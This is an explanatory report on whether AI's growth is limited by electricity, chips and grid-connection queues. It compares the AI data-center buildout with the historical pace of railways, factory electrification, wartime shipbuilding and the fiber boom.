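# Power, chips and data-center bottlenecks: does AI face the physical limits that paced railways and electrification?

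## What does it mean to say that AI is running into physical limits?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialized computer chips. Companies house these chips by the hundred thousand in data centers, the largest of which need as much electricity as a city. In 2025 and 2026 almost everything these sites need was scarce: connections to the electric grid, transformers, gas turbines, advanced chips and, in some places, permits. Some analysts infer that AI can grow no faster than the slow infrastructure of earlier eras, and they usually cite railways and electrification. Others expect money, substitute technologies and political priority to turn each shortage into a delay or a higher price. Which view is right affects how fast AI will improve, because developers have relied heavily on ever more computing power to build better models.

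### From model to power plant

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, needs electricity at two stages. The first is training, in which chips run vast amounts of text through the model and adjust it a little at a time. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training a recent leading model takes about 10^26 calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Developers use many times as much compute (the amount of calculation available) on experiments and failed attempts as on the final run. The second stage is inference, or answering users. A short question to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion users by June 2026.

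The chips in an AI data center sit close together so that they can exchange data quickly, which concentrates their heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, that holds 72 processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove the Nvidia rack's heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which large chillers outside the building cool.

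OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how much power a large AI data center needs. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electric utilities' research institute, the site was to hold 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At about 1,000 watts each, the chips alone need 0.4 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses raise the total to about 2.5 times that, or 1 GW, close to the 1.2 GW its developers planned. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $32 billion and the construction time at about two years.

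Most large data centers connect to the grid, where high-voltage lines carry electricity from distant plants to a substation and transformers lower the voltage for the site. Some also burn natural gas in their own turbines. Abilene was to begin that way and draw more from the grid as it grew. Diesel generators provide emergency backup, and the plans for one Anthropic and Amazon site include 238 of them. US air pollution rules limit them to that role, because running diesel generators at gigawatt scale could exceed a major permitting threshold within hours.

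A site's published size can refer to IT power, which runs only the computing hardware, or facility power, which also covers cooling and losses and is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the biggest site by IT power in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts a traditional data center at 10 to 25 megawatts.

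Better chips have not stopped this growth, and EPRI offers a simple formula to show why. Growth in the power needed for training equals growth in compute, divided by growth in the length of training runs times growth in energy efficiency. Compute for the leading models has risen about fourfold a year. Runs have lengthened by about 26 percent a year, which spreads the work over more days, and leading chips have done about 40 percent more calculation per watt each year. So

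4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.27,

and the power behind the largest training run more than doubles annually. EPRI projects that a single run, which took 0.1 to 0.15 GW in 2025, will need more than 4 GW by 2030. The formula has a weakness that EPRI acknowledges: its terms are not independent. A developer with a more efficient chip may simply do more training with the same power.

### The size of the demand

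At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips would have needed about 30 GW to run all at once, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying the number of chips that the major manufacturers had sold by each chip's maximum rated power, and then by 2.5 to account for the rest of the facility. This is a generous estimate of capacity because it assumes that every chip sold was installed and running at full power. Epoch AI also had to extrapolate some manufacturers' sales for the final quarter. Two months earlier, its data center guide had put AI data centers in the United States at about 5 GW. The two figures are hard to reconcile because the United States has a large share of the world's AI capacity, so growth rates calculated from a mix of such estimates may be unreliable.

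Projections for 2030 vary even more, partly because they count different things. EPRI expected US AI capacity to grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW, and got broadly similar results from chip deliveries, company spending and data on individual sites. Ostrovsky projects 100 GW for the United States if the recent trend continues. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts over 80 GW of US data centers that could open by 2030 if the power sector can serve them. The highest projection is from the research organization RAND, cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). It is up to 327 GW for AI worldwide, assuming chip supply keeps growing exponentially.

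The IEA is much more cautious. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* covers the energy actually consumed by data centers of every kind, and projects that it will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or from an average of about 55 GW to about 108 GW. The AI-focused part triples over those five years, which means growth of about 25 percent a year. That part grew by 50 percent in 2025, so the agency's central case already includes a marked slowdown. Much of the spread among these forecasts seems to arise because some extend a trend in chips or power, while the IEA marks down the faster near-term scenarios because of bottlenecks.

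### The coal forecast of 1999

Forecasters have been badly wrong about computers and electricity before. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" in *Forbes*. They estimated that the Internet accounted for about 8 percent of US electricity demand, and all computing for about 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy "within the next decade". Their research was for the Greening Earth Society, an arm of a coal industry association. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the quarrel that followed.

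Huber and Mills started from too high a figure, assuming that a typical PC with its peripherals drew 1,000 watts. Scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with colleagues from government and industry, replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts, and that an office PC, monitor and printer averaged about 60 watts when idle time was included. In December 1999 a memo from the laboratory, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, cut Mills's estimate of the Internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. By 2010 data centers accounted for about 2 percent of US electricity use, according to a study that NASEO, the association of US state energy officials, compares with the old forecast of half. The 2 percent figure leaves out the PCs on people's desks, but they don't come close to making up the difference.

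Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who disputed the forecast at the time, regards it as a warning about AI. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, gives the target year as 2020, although the original wording implies about 2009. He writes that between 1997 and 2003 power companies ordered more than 225 GW of new US capacity, misled into expecting urgent demand from computing and other uses. Most of that capacity proved unnecessary, and demand took a decade or two to catch up. The forecasters had mainly missed improvements in efficiency. In the years up to 2018, computing services grew by 550 percent while data centers' electricity use worldwide rose by 6 percent. Lovins thinks AI could produce the same kind of bubble.

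The parallel is only partial. Efficiency no longer cancels growth as it once did, and by Lovins's own figures, data centers' share of US electricity rose from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 4.4 percent in 2023. He was also writing in May 2025, when AI's effect on national demand was barely visible, and the IEA has since recorded the 50 percent rise in consumption at AI-focused sites. Still, the episode gives good reason to distrust long extrapolations. It also counts against the view that power supply cannot grow quickly, because the US industry, misled or not, added about 242 GW of gas-fired capacity in the five years from 2000 to 2004.

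### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that AI is "hitting physical limits" may mean either of two things. The weak claim is that shortages of power, equipment, chips or permits make AI capacity arrive later than it otherwise would. The strong claim is that AI can grow no faster than earlier infrastructure did, however much money and demand there is.

The IEA's language is close to the weak form. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes physical bottlenecks that limit how fast data centers can expand "in the near term", and the agency says extra growth is possible after 2030, once investment has relieved the bottlenecks.

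CSIS comes closer to the strong form, at least for the United States. Its paper on the electricity bottleneck calls power supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. It cites waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and says hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that build the largest data centers) have more chips than they can power. A second CSIS paper, *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, argues that power, rather than silicon, "now sets the upper bound" on how quickly new compute can come online.

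Neither paper makes the strong claim, however. The second says that markets can address such constraints over time, and its main concern is that China will not wait. The first reports that more than 80 GW could open by 2030, which would be very fast growth by any historical standard. Power can still be a binding constraint during such growth, because a binding constraint is just the input that determines output at the moment. It could be the binding constraint every year until 2030 while the supply of power to data centers doubled twice.

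Epoch AI is on the other side. Ostrovsky's answer to whether US energy production will keep up with data centers is "Probably", mainly because electricity costs little compared with the chips it powers. Even so, EPRI and Epoch AI write in their joint report that fourfold annual growth in training compute must slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s. Few people on either side would deny that exponential growth will end, but they disagree about whether physical supply will end it soon and how slow growth would then be.

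### Delay, price and ceiling

A shortage can affect AI in three ways. It can make the same capacity arrive later, raise the price of capacity that arrives on time, or set a ceiling on how much suppliers can add each year, whatever buyers offer to pay.

According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing by a factor of 2.3 each year. Suppose a country has 10 GW of AI capacity and its total grows at this rate. The table compares uninterrupted growth with a one-year halt, after which growth resumes at the same rate, and with a ceiling that limits additions to 13 GW a year, the amount the country adds in the first year.

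| Years from now | No shortage (GW) | One-year delay (GW) | Ceiling of 13 GW a year (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 23 | 10 | 23 |
| 2 | 53 | 23 | 36 |
| 3 | 121 | 53 | 49 |
| 4 | 279 | 121 | 62 |
| 5 | 640 | 279 | 75 |

These numbers illustrate the shape of the curves and are not forecasts, since the growth rate describes a record for single sites rather than any country's total. The one-year delay leaves a country with 2.3 times less capacity at every later date, which is a serious loss, but the country still grows as fast as before. The ceiling does no harm at first, and for two years the country with the ceiling is ahead of the delayed one. But its growth is now linear, so by the fifth year it is adding only about 21 percent to its capacity and has little more than a quarter of the delayed country's capacity.

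Higher prices usually reduce capacity about as much as a short delay would. If each new gigawatt costs 10 percent more and budgets stay on the same path, buyers get about 9 percent less capacity, the same loss as starting six weeks late on this curve. Developers often prefer paying more to waiting. CSIS gives the example of xAI, which rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis site because a grid connection would have taken too long, even though their unit costs were far higher than a large power plant's.

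The test of the strong claim is therefore whether the curve bends, meaning that the annual growth rate falls. If every project is a year late, the curve only shifts to the right, which supports only the weak claim. In the first two or three years, missed targets alone aren't enough to distinguish a shift from a bend. The annual growth rate is more informative, but waiting times that lengthen every year also reduce it. If each year adds three months to the wait, capacity doubles about every 13 months instead of every ten. A ceiling can also rise as manufacturers build new factories, and a ceiling on power limits compute less tightly because newer chips do more with each watt. Growth would also slow if Lovins were right and the demand failed to appear, though in that case queues would shorten and prices would fall.

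A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. The forecaster looks first at how those cases usually went, then at what is different about the new one. The choice of class matters for AI because railways and electric grids took decades to spread, and a forecaster who starts from them will expect growth to slow much sooner than one who starts from AI's own recent growth.

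## What set the pace of railways and electrification?

Railways and electric grids took decades to spread, and slow construction was only part of the reason. Companies first have to build a network, which takes land, materials, workers and money. Their customers then have to rearrange factories, farms and habits around it, which can take longer than construction. Only the construction delays resemble a shortage of power or chips. The time customers take to adapt is relevant to how soon AI changes the economy, but it is poor evidence about how fast companies can build data centers.

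### Railways: land, labor and money

Britain had 98 miles of railway in 1830 and 10,433 in 1860, according to Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, a history of the speculative boom of the 1840s known as the Railway Mania. For the United States, FRED's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*, a series hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, records the miles added each year from 1831. Summed by decade, the two sources give:

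| Ten years to | Miles added, Britain | Miles added, United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 1,400 | 2,795 |
| 1850 | 5,123 | 6,203 |
| 1860 | 3,812 | 21,605 |
| 1870 | – | 22,096 |
| 1880 | – | 40,340 |
| 1890 | – | 73,441 |
| 1900 | – | 27,559 |

Odlyzko's figures stop in 1860, when the British network was nearly half complete. Brooke's *The Railway Navvy* (1989) puts the total built in the United Kingdom before the First World War at just over 23,000 route miles.

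These networks absorbed a large share of national income. In 1847 British investors put about £44 million into railways, equal to 7.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and half of all investment in the country. According to Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, American railroad building averaged about 2.5 percent of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s and peaked at close to 5 percent in the early 1870s. He puts projected spending on AI infrastructure at 2 to 3 percent of GDP.

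Land was the most obvious obstacle in Britain, where it delayed railways and made them more expensive but did not limit how much companies could build. A railway company needed Parliament's permission before it could force owners to sell, and a Parliament full of landowners insisted on long hearings. After approval, a company usually took about a year to start work and several more to finish. Owners also knew they could hold out for high prices. The Peel Web, a site on British history, puts the cost of a mile of railway in 1860 at £54,152 in the United Kingdom and £13,000 in America, although some of that gap must come from heavier engineering. Even so, Parliament authorized 91 miles in 1843 and 4,538 in 1846.

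In the American West, the government gave railroads land. Federal grants to railroads totaled 131 million acres, and states granted another 49 million, according to Cain's *Transportation*, a chapter of *Historical Statistics of the United States*. The land was worth almost nothing until a railroad reached it. The company building the line received alternate sections along the route and could sell them at the higher price, while the government kept the sections in between and profited in the same way. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 added low-interest 30-year federal loans, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025).

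Labor was a relatively small problem, even though men dug most of the British network with picks and shovels. The history site The Victorian Web estimates that the railway workforce grew from roughly 50,000 in the 1830s to 200,000 by 1846. Brooke finds that contractors rarely struggled to recruit, because the countryside had a large surplus of farm workers and railway work paid better. In southern Gloucestershire a laborer could earn 11 to 14 pence a day on the railway, against 9 on the land (in modern decimal pence). Some places did run short. The contractors at Blisworth Cutting in Northamptonshire needed so many men that they posted agents on the roads to offer work to any man who passed. Workers everywhere also left for the harvest in summer, the best season for building. But most of the work took little training, which made these shortages much easier to fix than a shortage of specialists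 would have been. Skilled tradesmen made up only about 10 to 20 percent of the men on a typical line.

The evidence on iron is thinner. Earlier historians held that railway orders enlarged the iron and steel industries and so lowered their costs, which would mean that demand made iron less of a constraint over time. But Cain reports that later quantitative work found their claims for the railroad exaggerated.

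Lack of money did more than any of these to stop construction. Parliament authorized about 9,400 miles of line between 1844 and 1847, but companies had opened only about 5,200 more miles by 1852. New authorizations fell to 8 miles in 1850. Construction took longer to fall, because investors who had already paid for half a railway preferred to finish it and earn a small return. In 1848, well after the excitement had died, companies opened 1,400 miles, as many as in the ten years to 1840. Annual investment then fell from £44 million to under £10 million by 1852.

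The American swings were wilder. Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a second line to the west coast, but by early 1873 he had raised only $14 million. He began lending the railroad his depositors' money, and in September his bank failed. Within two years a third of all US railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. New construction dropped from 7,379 miles in 1871 to 1,711 in 1875, and did not pass its 1871 level again until 1881. The bank failure cannot fully explain the drop, because construction had been falling since 1872. Ahamed points to earlier trouble: the Franco-Prussian War had disrupted the European markets that financed American lines, and barely 100 of some 350 railroad companies were paying dividends by the fall of 1872. Construction collapsed twice more, falling by 74 percent between 1882 and 1885 and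 by 87 percent between 1887 and 1896.

The public took up the railways fairly quickly, though not as quickly as promoters had hoped. Revenue per mile in Britain fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848, because new track opened faster than traffic grew. It regained its 1845 level only in 1856, although total revenue more than tripled between 1845 and 1856. The spread of railways therefore depended mostly on how fast they were built, which in turn depended mostly on investors.

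### Electrification: wires and factory floors

Thomas Edison built his first central power stations in 1881, at Pearl Street in Manhattan and at Holborn in London, and was selling electricity within a year, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. A factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. But electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, rising to 25 percent in 1909 and 78 percent in 1929, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the standard account of how those factories electrified.

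The layout of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. One large engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and friction in them consumed between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

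Manufacturers first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old belts. In the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", with a motor and a short shaft for each cluster of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving hardly mattered. The large gains came with "unit drive", a motor on every machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and move one machine without disturbing the others. Manufacturers reported 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space and workforce. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as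 much power.

To get those gains, a firm had to redesign its factory and often had to put up a new building. It also had to buy far more motors, and because each needed enough power for its machine's heaviest work, their total capacity was often five to seven times what group drive required. Engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

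The supply of electricity does not seem to have been the main obstacle after about 1900. Between 1899 and 1909, 60 to 70 percent of factory motor capacity ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves, as some data centers do now, so a firm that wanted motors did not have to wait for a utility. Self-generation may have been a response to an inadequate grid, but even with that option manufacturers took another two decades to finish the switch to electric power. Supply had mattered more at the start. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower, and in the early 1890s utilities often could not sell large amounts of power at a good price, or at all.

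The economist Paul David drew a lesson from this history in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. His dynamo argument was that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after firms reorganize around it, which they do slowly because their old plants still work. David and Wright (1999), in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, describe a pause of about three decades when American factory output grew less than 1 percentage point a year faster than the labor and capital it used. After 1919 the difference rose above 5 percentage points. The timing fits the spread of unit drive, but much else changed in American industry after the First World War. Individual plants provide better evidence of cause. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, uses North Carolina records from 1905 to 1926 and finds that manufacturers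 who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not.

About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920 and about two-thirds in 1930, but only about one farm in ten had it by then. Farms had to wait for power lines, which were unprofitable to build because a utility had to string miles of wire to reach a handful of customers. Most farms got power only after the federal government began lending money for rural lines in the mid-1930s.

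Factories electrified late mainly because their owners had not worked out what to do with motors, and more generators would not have helped much. People who expect AI to transform the economy slowly often cite this history, known as the dynamo argument, and they may be right, but it does not support the claim that physical shortages will hold AI back.

### War, air conditioning and fiber

American shipbuilding in the Second World War grew faster than any railway. According to shipping historians whom Cain quotes, the United States built 1 million tons of merchant ships in 1941 and more than 17 million by 1943. Henry Kaiser, an industrialist who had never built a ship before 1941, assembled standard Liberty ships from prefabricated sections. He replaced riveting with welding, which a worker could learn in a month. The time to build a ship fell from 105 days to 14 in a year and a half. The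 expansion required a government that would buy every ship, a standard design, and an economy that was already industrial. After the First World War, a similar program had left so many surplus ships that American yards built no new vessel for world commerce between 1922 and 1928.

Growth in electricity use after World War II is a closer precedent for AI. Americans were buying air conditioners, refrigerators and washing machines, and between the 1950s and the 1970s electricity use grew by 5 percent a year or more, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. From 2005 to 2023 it was almost flat. If US AI capacity rises from 5 to 50 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030, as EPRI expects, it will add 45 GW to average US use of a little under 500 GW. That is roughly 2 percent a year, less than half the postwar rate, even if every chip runs at full power. The comparison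 understates the difficulty for AI in one respect, because postwar demand was spread across the country and a single AI site can need a gigawatt.

The fiber-optic boom of the 1990s shows how far construction can exceed use. Annual capital spending by US telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. When the sector crashed, less than 3 percent of the fiber was in use. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance networks cost around $100 billion. Physical supply does not seem to have been much of a constraint, and the boom ended because the companies had built far more capacity than they could sell.

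### How quickly each one doubled

These cases can be compared by their doubling times. A quantity that grows from *A* to *B* in *n* years doubles every *n* × ln 2 ÷ ln(*B* ÷ *A*) years. British railways grew from 1,498 to 6,621 miles between 1840 and 1850, so their length doubled about every 4.7 years (10 × 0.693 ÷ 1.486). The figures used for factory motors are Devine's percentages multiplied by his totals for all mechanical power.

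| Case | What grew | Period | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Miles open | 1830–1840 | 2.5 |
| British railways | Miles open | 1840–1850 | 4.7 |
| US railways | Miles built to date | 1850–1860 | 5.7 |
| US railways | Miles built to date | 1870–1890 | 12 |
| US factory motors | Horsepower installed | 1889–1899 | About 2 |
| US factory motors | Horsepower installed | 1909–1929 | 7 |
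| US electricity use | Annual consumption | 1950s–1970s | 14 or less |
| US merchant ships | Annual tonnage built | 1941–1943 | 0.5 |
| US telecommunications | Annual capital spending | 1995–2000 | 3.7 |
| Largest AI data center | Power capacity | Since mid-2024 | 0.8 |
| AI-focused data centers | Annual electricity use | 2025 | 1.7 |

In the table, AI appears to be growing several times faster than the mature railways did, and only wartime shipbuilding grew faster. But this comparison is seriously flawed because AI started from a small base, which is easier to double, and relied on a grid that others had spent a century building. Factory motors doubled about every two years while they were a novelty and every seven once they were common, and British railways slowed in the same way. Compared with railways and motors in their first decade, AI-focused data centers as a whole are growing only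 slightly faster. The record for the largest single site is a poor guide to total growth, since one company can break it with one project.

The rows also mix annual amounts with accumulated totals. Miles of track and installed horsepower are totals, so they cannot change as suddenly as the annual figures for ships and telecommunications spending, which can jump when a buyer places large orders.

### Does the history carry over to AI?

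The pattern may carry over to AI because data centers, like railways, are expensive and need land, permission, heavy equipment and patient investors. As with the railways of 1846, approvals take a long time and some projects will never be built. Ahamed also sees a familiar shift in financing, as technology companies that used to pay for construction out of profits turn to debt. But AI differs from earlier infrastructure in how long its equipment lasts, in its geography, and perhaps in who earns the money.

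Track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, and power plants built between the wars lasted 40 or 50 years. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, an essay by Kshirsagar from Princeton's technology policy clinic, puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. That is pessimistic, since the large cloud companies assume closer to five or six years in their accounts. Even so, short lives make a limit on chip production more serious than a limit on rail production. A country that lays 5,000 miles of track a year keeps adding to its network for decades. If factories can supply 20 GW of chips a year and each chip lasts five years, the total can never exceed 100 GW, because by then every new chip replaces an old one. A funding crisis would also do more damage to AI than to railways, because a five-year pause in buying chips would leave companies with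 obsolete ones, while the railways of 1873 were still there in 1878.

Chips' short lives help when power is the scarce input, though, because the grid connection, substation and building outlast them. If chips continue to do about 40 percent more calculation per watt each year, a company that replaces five-year-old chips gets more than five times the compute from the same power supply, whereas no railway could multiply its capacity that much without laying track.

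A railway needs a continuous route, so its builders had to deal with every landowner along the way. Electrification needed a wire to every home and farm. AI companies need perhaps a few hundred large sites, can often choose among several places for each, and reach their customers over the existing Internet. This is probably the strongest reason to expect AI capacity to grow faster than the old networks did. This advantage is smaller when a site needs a new high-voltage line, which has to cross many people's land as a railway did.

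Who earns the money affects how long investors will keep paying. In 1890, railroads returned 43 percent a year to American society on the capital invested in them, but the railroad companies captured only 8 percent of that return, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute of research by Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg. Kshirsagar thinks AI companies could keep much more. Railroads charged by weight and distance, knew little about their customers' profits, and could not easily go into farming. A company that sells access to an AI model can see which uses are succeeding and launch a competing product, and no regulator caps its prices. If Kshirsagar is right, AI investment could pay for itself where railway investment often did not, and construction could continue for longer.

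But regulation cannot explain why railroads were poor investments in 1873. Congress did not pass the Interstate Commerce Act until 1887, and the act had little force for nearly two decades. The companies that defaulted in the 1870s had built duplicate lines and lines through thinly settled country. Competition could also make AI companies poor investments, especially if developers keep releasing models that anyone can run. Kshirsagar himself names such releases as the main counterweight.

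### Three predictions

If AI followed this history, the sharpest slowdown in construction would probably come from a loss of funding, and it would show up as canceled orders rather than long queues. Britain's experience suggests that construction could stay high for a year or two after investors lost confidence, because half-finished projects are worth completing.

The forecaster would also expect AI capacity's percentage growth to slow long before the number of gigawatts added each year peaks. The American rail network took about twice as long to double after 1860 as it had in the 1850s, but builders did not set their annual record for new track until 1887. The railway history doesn't show when AI's growth would slow, and slower percentage growth would not by itself show that AI had reached a supply limit.

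By the dynamo argument, productivity should also lag behind capacity, perhaps by many years, because firms have to redesign their work around AI. The lag may be shorter this time. Ahamed notes that people have taken up language models faster than almost any major technology of the past century, and a firm can try one without rebuilding its factory. But firms that try a tool don't necessarily reorganize around it, as the Taftville mill illustrates. If the lag is long, revenue may disappoint the investors paying for the data centers, and construction could then stop.

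## Why does it take years to connect a data center to the grid?

A large data center needs wires and transformers that can deliver its power, and power plants in the region that can generate it. In the United States, developers of both data centers and power plants have to wait in an interconnection queue, a list of projects waiting for a grid operator or utility to study and approve their connection. Proposed power plants and batteries wait in one queue, while large loads, meaning single customers big enough to need their own grid study, wait in another. These large loads are now mainly data centers. Delays to power plants affect data centers too, because a region that connects customers faster than plants eventually runs short of generation.

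Grid operators run the power system across a region. The largest in the United States, PJM, serves 67 million people in Washington, DC, and 13 states, mostly in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, tracks connection requests from data centers and other large power users across its whole system. PJM has no system-wide queue for these requests, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Local utilities in its region take them and tell PJM once a year how much new demand to expect. This is probably one reason why the best national statistics on grid connections cover only power plants.

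### From request to construction

Both queues follow much the same steps, which Works in Progress sets out in order:

1. **Request.** The developer applies to connect a project of a given size at a given place.
2. **System impact study.** Engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid and simulate the flow of power at peak demand. If a line or transformer would overload, the grid needs an upgrade.
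3. **Cost estimate.** The developer sees the estimated cost of the upgrades and decides whether to continue. Almost 40 percent of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. For those who stay, the operator works out the physical connection in detail and provides a second quote.
4. **Agreement.** The developer signs an interconnection agreement, a contract that settles operating terms and who pays for what.
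5. **Construction.** The utility builds the upgrades.

Grid-connection studies alone can take more than a year. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) covers a batch of power plants that went through three rounds of system impact studies, which averaged 120, 183 and 152 days, or about 15 months in all. The batch shrank from 306 projects in the first round to 216 in the second and 130 in the third. In the first half of 2025, 84 projects withdrew.

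### How one withdrawal delays the projects behind it

When a grid operator studies projects one at a time, each study assumes that the projects ahead in line will be built, along with any upgrades they have agreed to pay for. If one withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies of those behind it.

Suppose a substation has room for 300 megawatts (MW) of new projects, and a $60 million upgrade would make room for 600 MW more. Four projects apply in order. Project A fits in the existing room. Project B does not, so it pays for the upgrade. Projects C and D fit in the room that B's upgrade creates and pay nothing. The table shows how each project's bill, in millions of dollars, changes when others leave.

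| Project | Size (MW) | One at a time: first study | B leaves | B and C leave | Studied together: first study | B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 300 | 60 | – | – | 20 | – |
| C | 200 | 0 | 60 | – | 13 | 20 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 7 | 10 |

If B loses its financing and withdraws, nobody is paying for the upgrade, so the operator has to restudy C and D. C now owes $60 million. If C can't afford that and also withdraws, the operator has to restudy D, and the $60 million bill falls on D, the smallest of the four projects. If each restudy takes six months, D has lost a year because of other companies' decisions. Works in Progress describes an extreme real case in which a restudy raised a 242 MW wind project's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project had started operating.

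The main remedy, shown in the last two columns, is to study projects in clusters. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, told the operators under its authority to do this and to demand larger deposits and better proof of readiness. In a cluster, the four projects share the cost in proportion to their size. When B leaves, the others each pay 50% more, but the operator needs only one restudy and no project's bill jumps from zero to $60 million.

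Studying projects in clusters doesn't prevent late withdrawals, which still raise costs for the projects that remain. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that more than a third of withdrawals in 2024 came during the detailed connection study or at the agreement stage, though only about a third of the withdrawn projects had data on when they withdrew.

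### How long the wait is

The laboratory's newest figures, published in July 2026, run to the end of 2025. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, the median power plant that signed an agreement in 2025 had applied well over three years earlier. The median time from request to operation was more than five years, although this figure covers only some regions. In the previous edition, Rand and colleagues reported that the typical time from request to operation rose from 22 months for plants built in 2008 to 36 months for those built in 2015 and 55 months for those built in 2024.

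A growing part of the delay comes after the studies are over. Among plants with usable records, the median time from agreement to operation rose from 11 months for those built in 2007 to 35 months for those built in 2024. In California, where recent waits have been especially long, solar developers were held up mostly because they had to find buyers, get permits and wait for transmission lines to be finished, so faster studies would not have helped them much.

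Most proposed power plants never open. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had been withdrawn. Even after signing a connection agreement, more than 40 percent of projects drop out.

The queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid has been shrinking since the end of 2023, when it held nearly 2,600 GW. By the end of 2025 it was down to 2,061 GW. For June 2026, S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables' Share Declines* (2026) gives 1,740 GW, and Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives 1,919 GW. The sources track different sets of utilities, so the trend within each is more reliable than a comparison between them.

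The decline came mainly from withdrawals, which exceeded 750 GW in 2025. But projects with an approved agreement make up more than 22 percent of the capacity in S&P Global's count, a higher share than before, and four grid operators, including ERCOT, signed agreements for record amounts of capacity in 2025.

The evidence for data centers is patchier. CSIS reported a wait of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, but that is an extreme case in a crowded market. PJM projects that studying new plants and large customers will take two years, and construction adds to that. Delays are longest where the region needs new high-voltage lines, which often take more than a decade, according to McKinsey's *Powering AI*.

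### Why the queues overstate demand

In April 2026 ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large loads. Its record peak demand was about 85 GW. If even half of these projects were real, Texas would have to more than triple its grid.

Nationally, McKinsey finds that requests from large loads are nine times the new data center demand it expects by 2030, which is about 84 GW of IT power or 120 GW in total. On either measure, the requests exceed the roughly 500 GW that the country uses on average. When McKinsey counted only contracted projects and those likely to move forward within 12 months, the total was still twice its projection. The projection may be too low, but no plausible error could account for a factor of nine.

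Many connection requests are duplicates. A company that wants one data center may apply in several places and build wherever it can get power first, so a 1 GW project can add 5 GW to the combined demand forecasts of five utilities. Other requests are speculative, made by small developers who don't yet have a customer but hope to secure a connection and sell the site to a company that can afford to build on it. Both practices make sense for applicants because applying has been cheap and a place in line can be valuable. But they lengthen the wait for everyone, which gives developers another reason to apply early and submit more applications.

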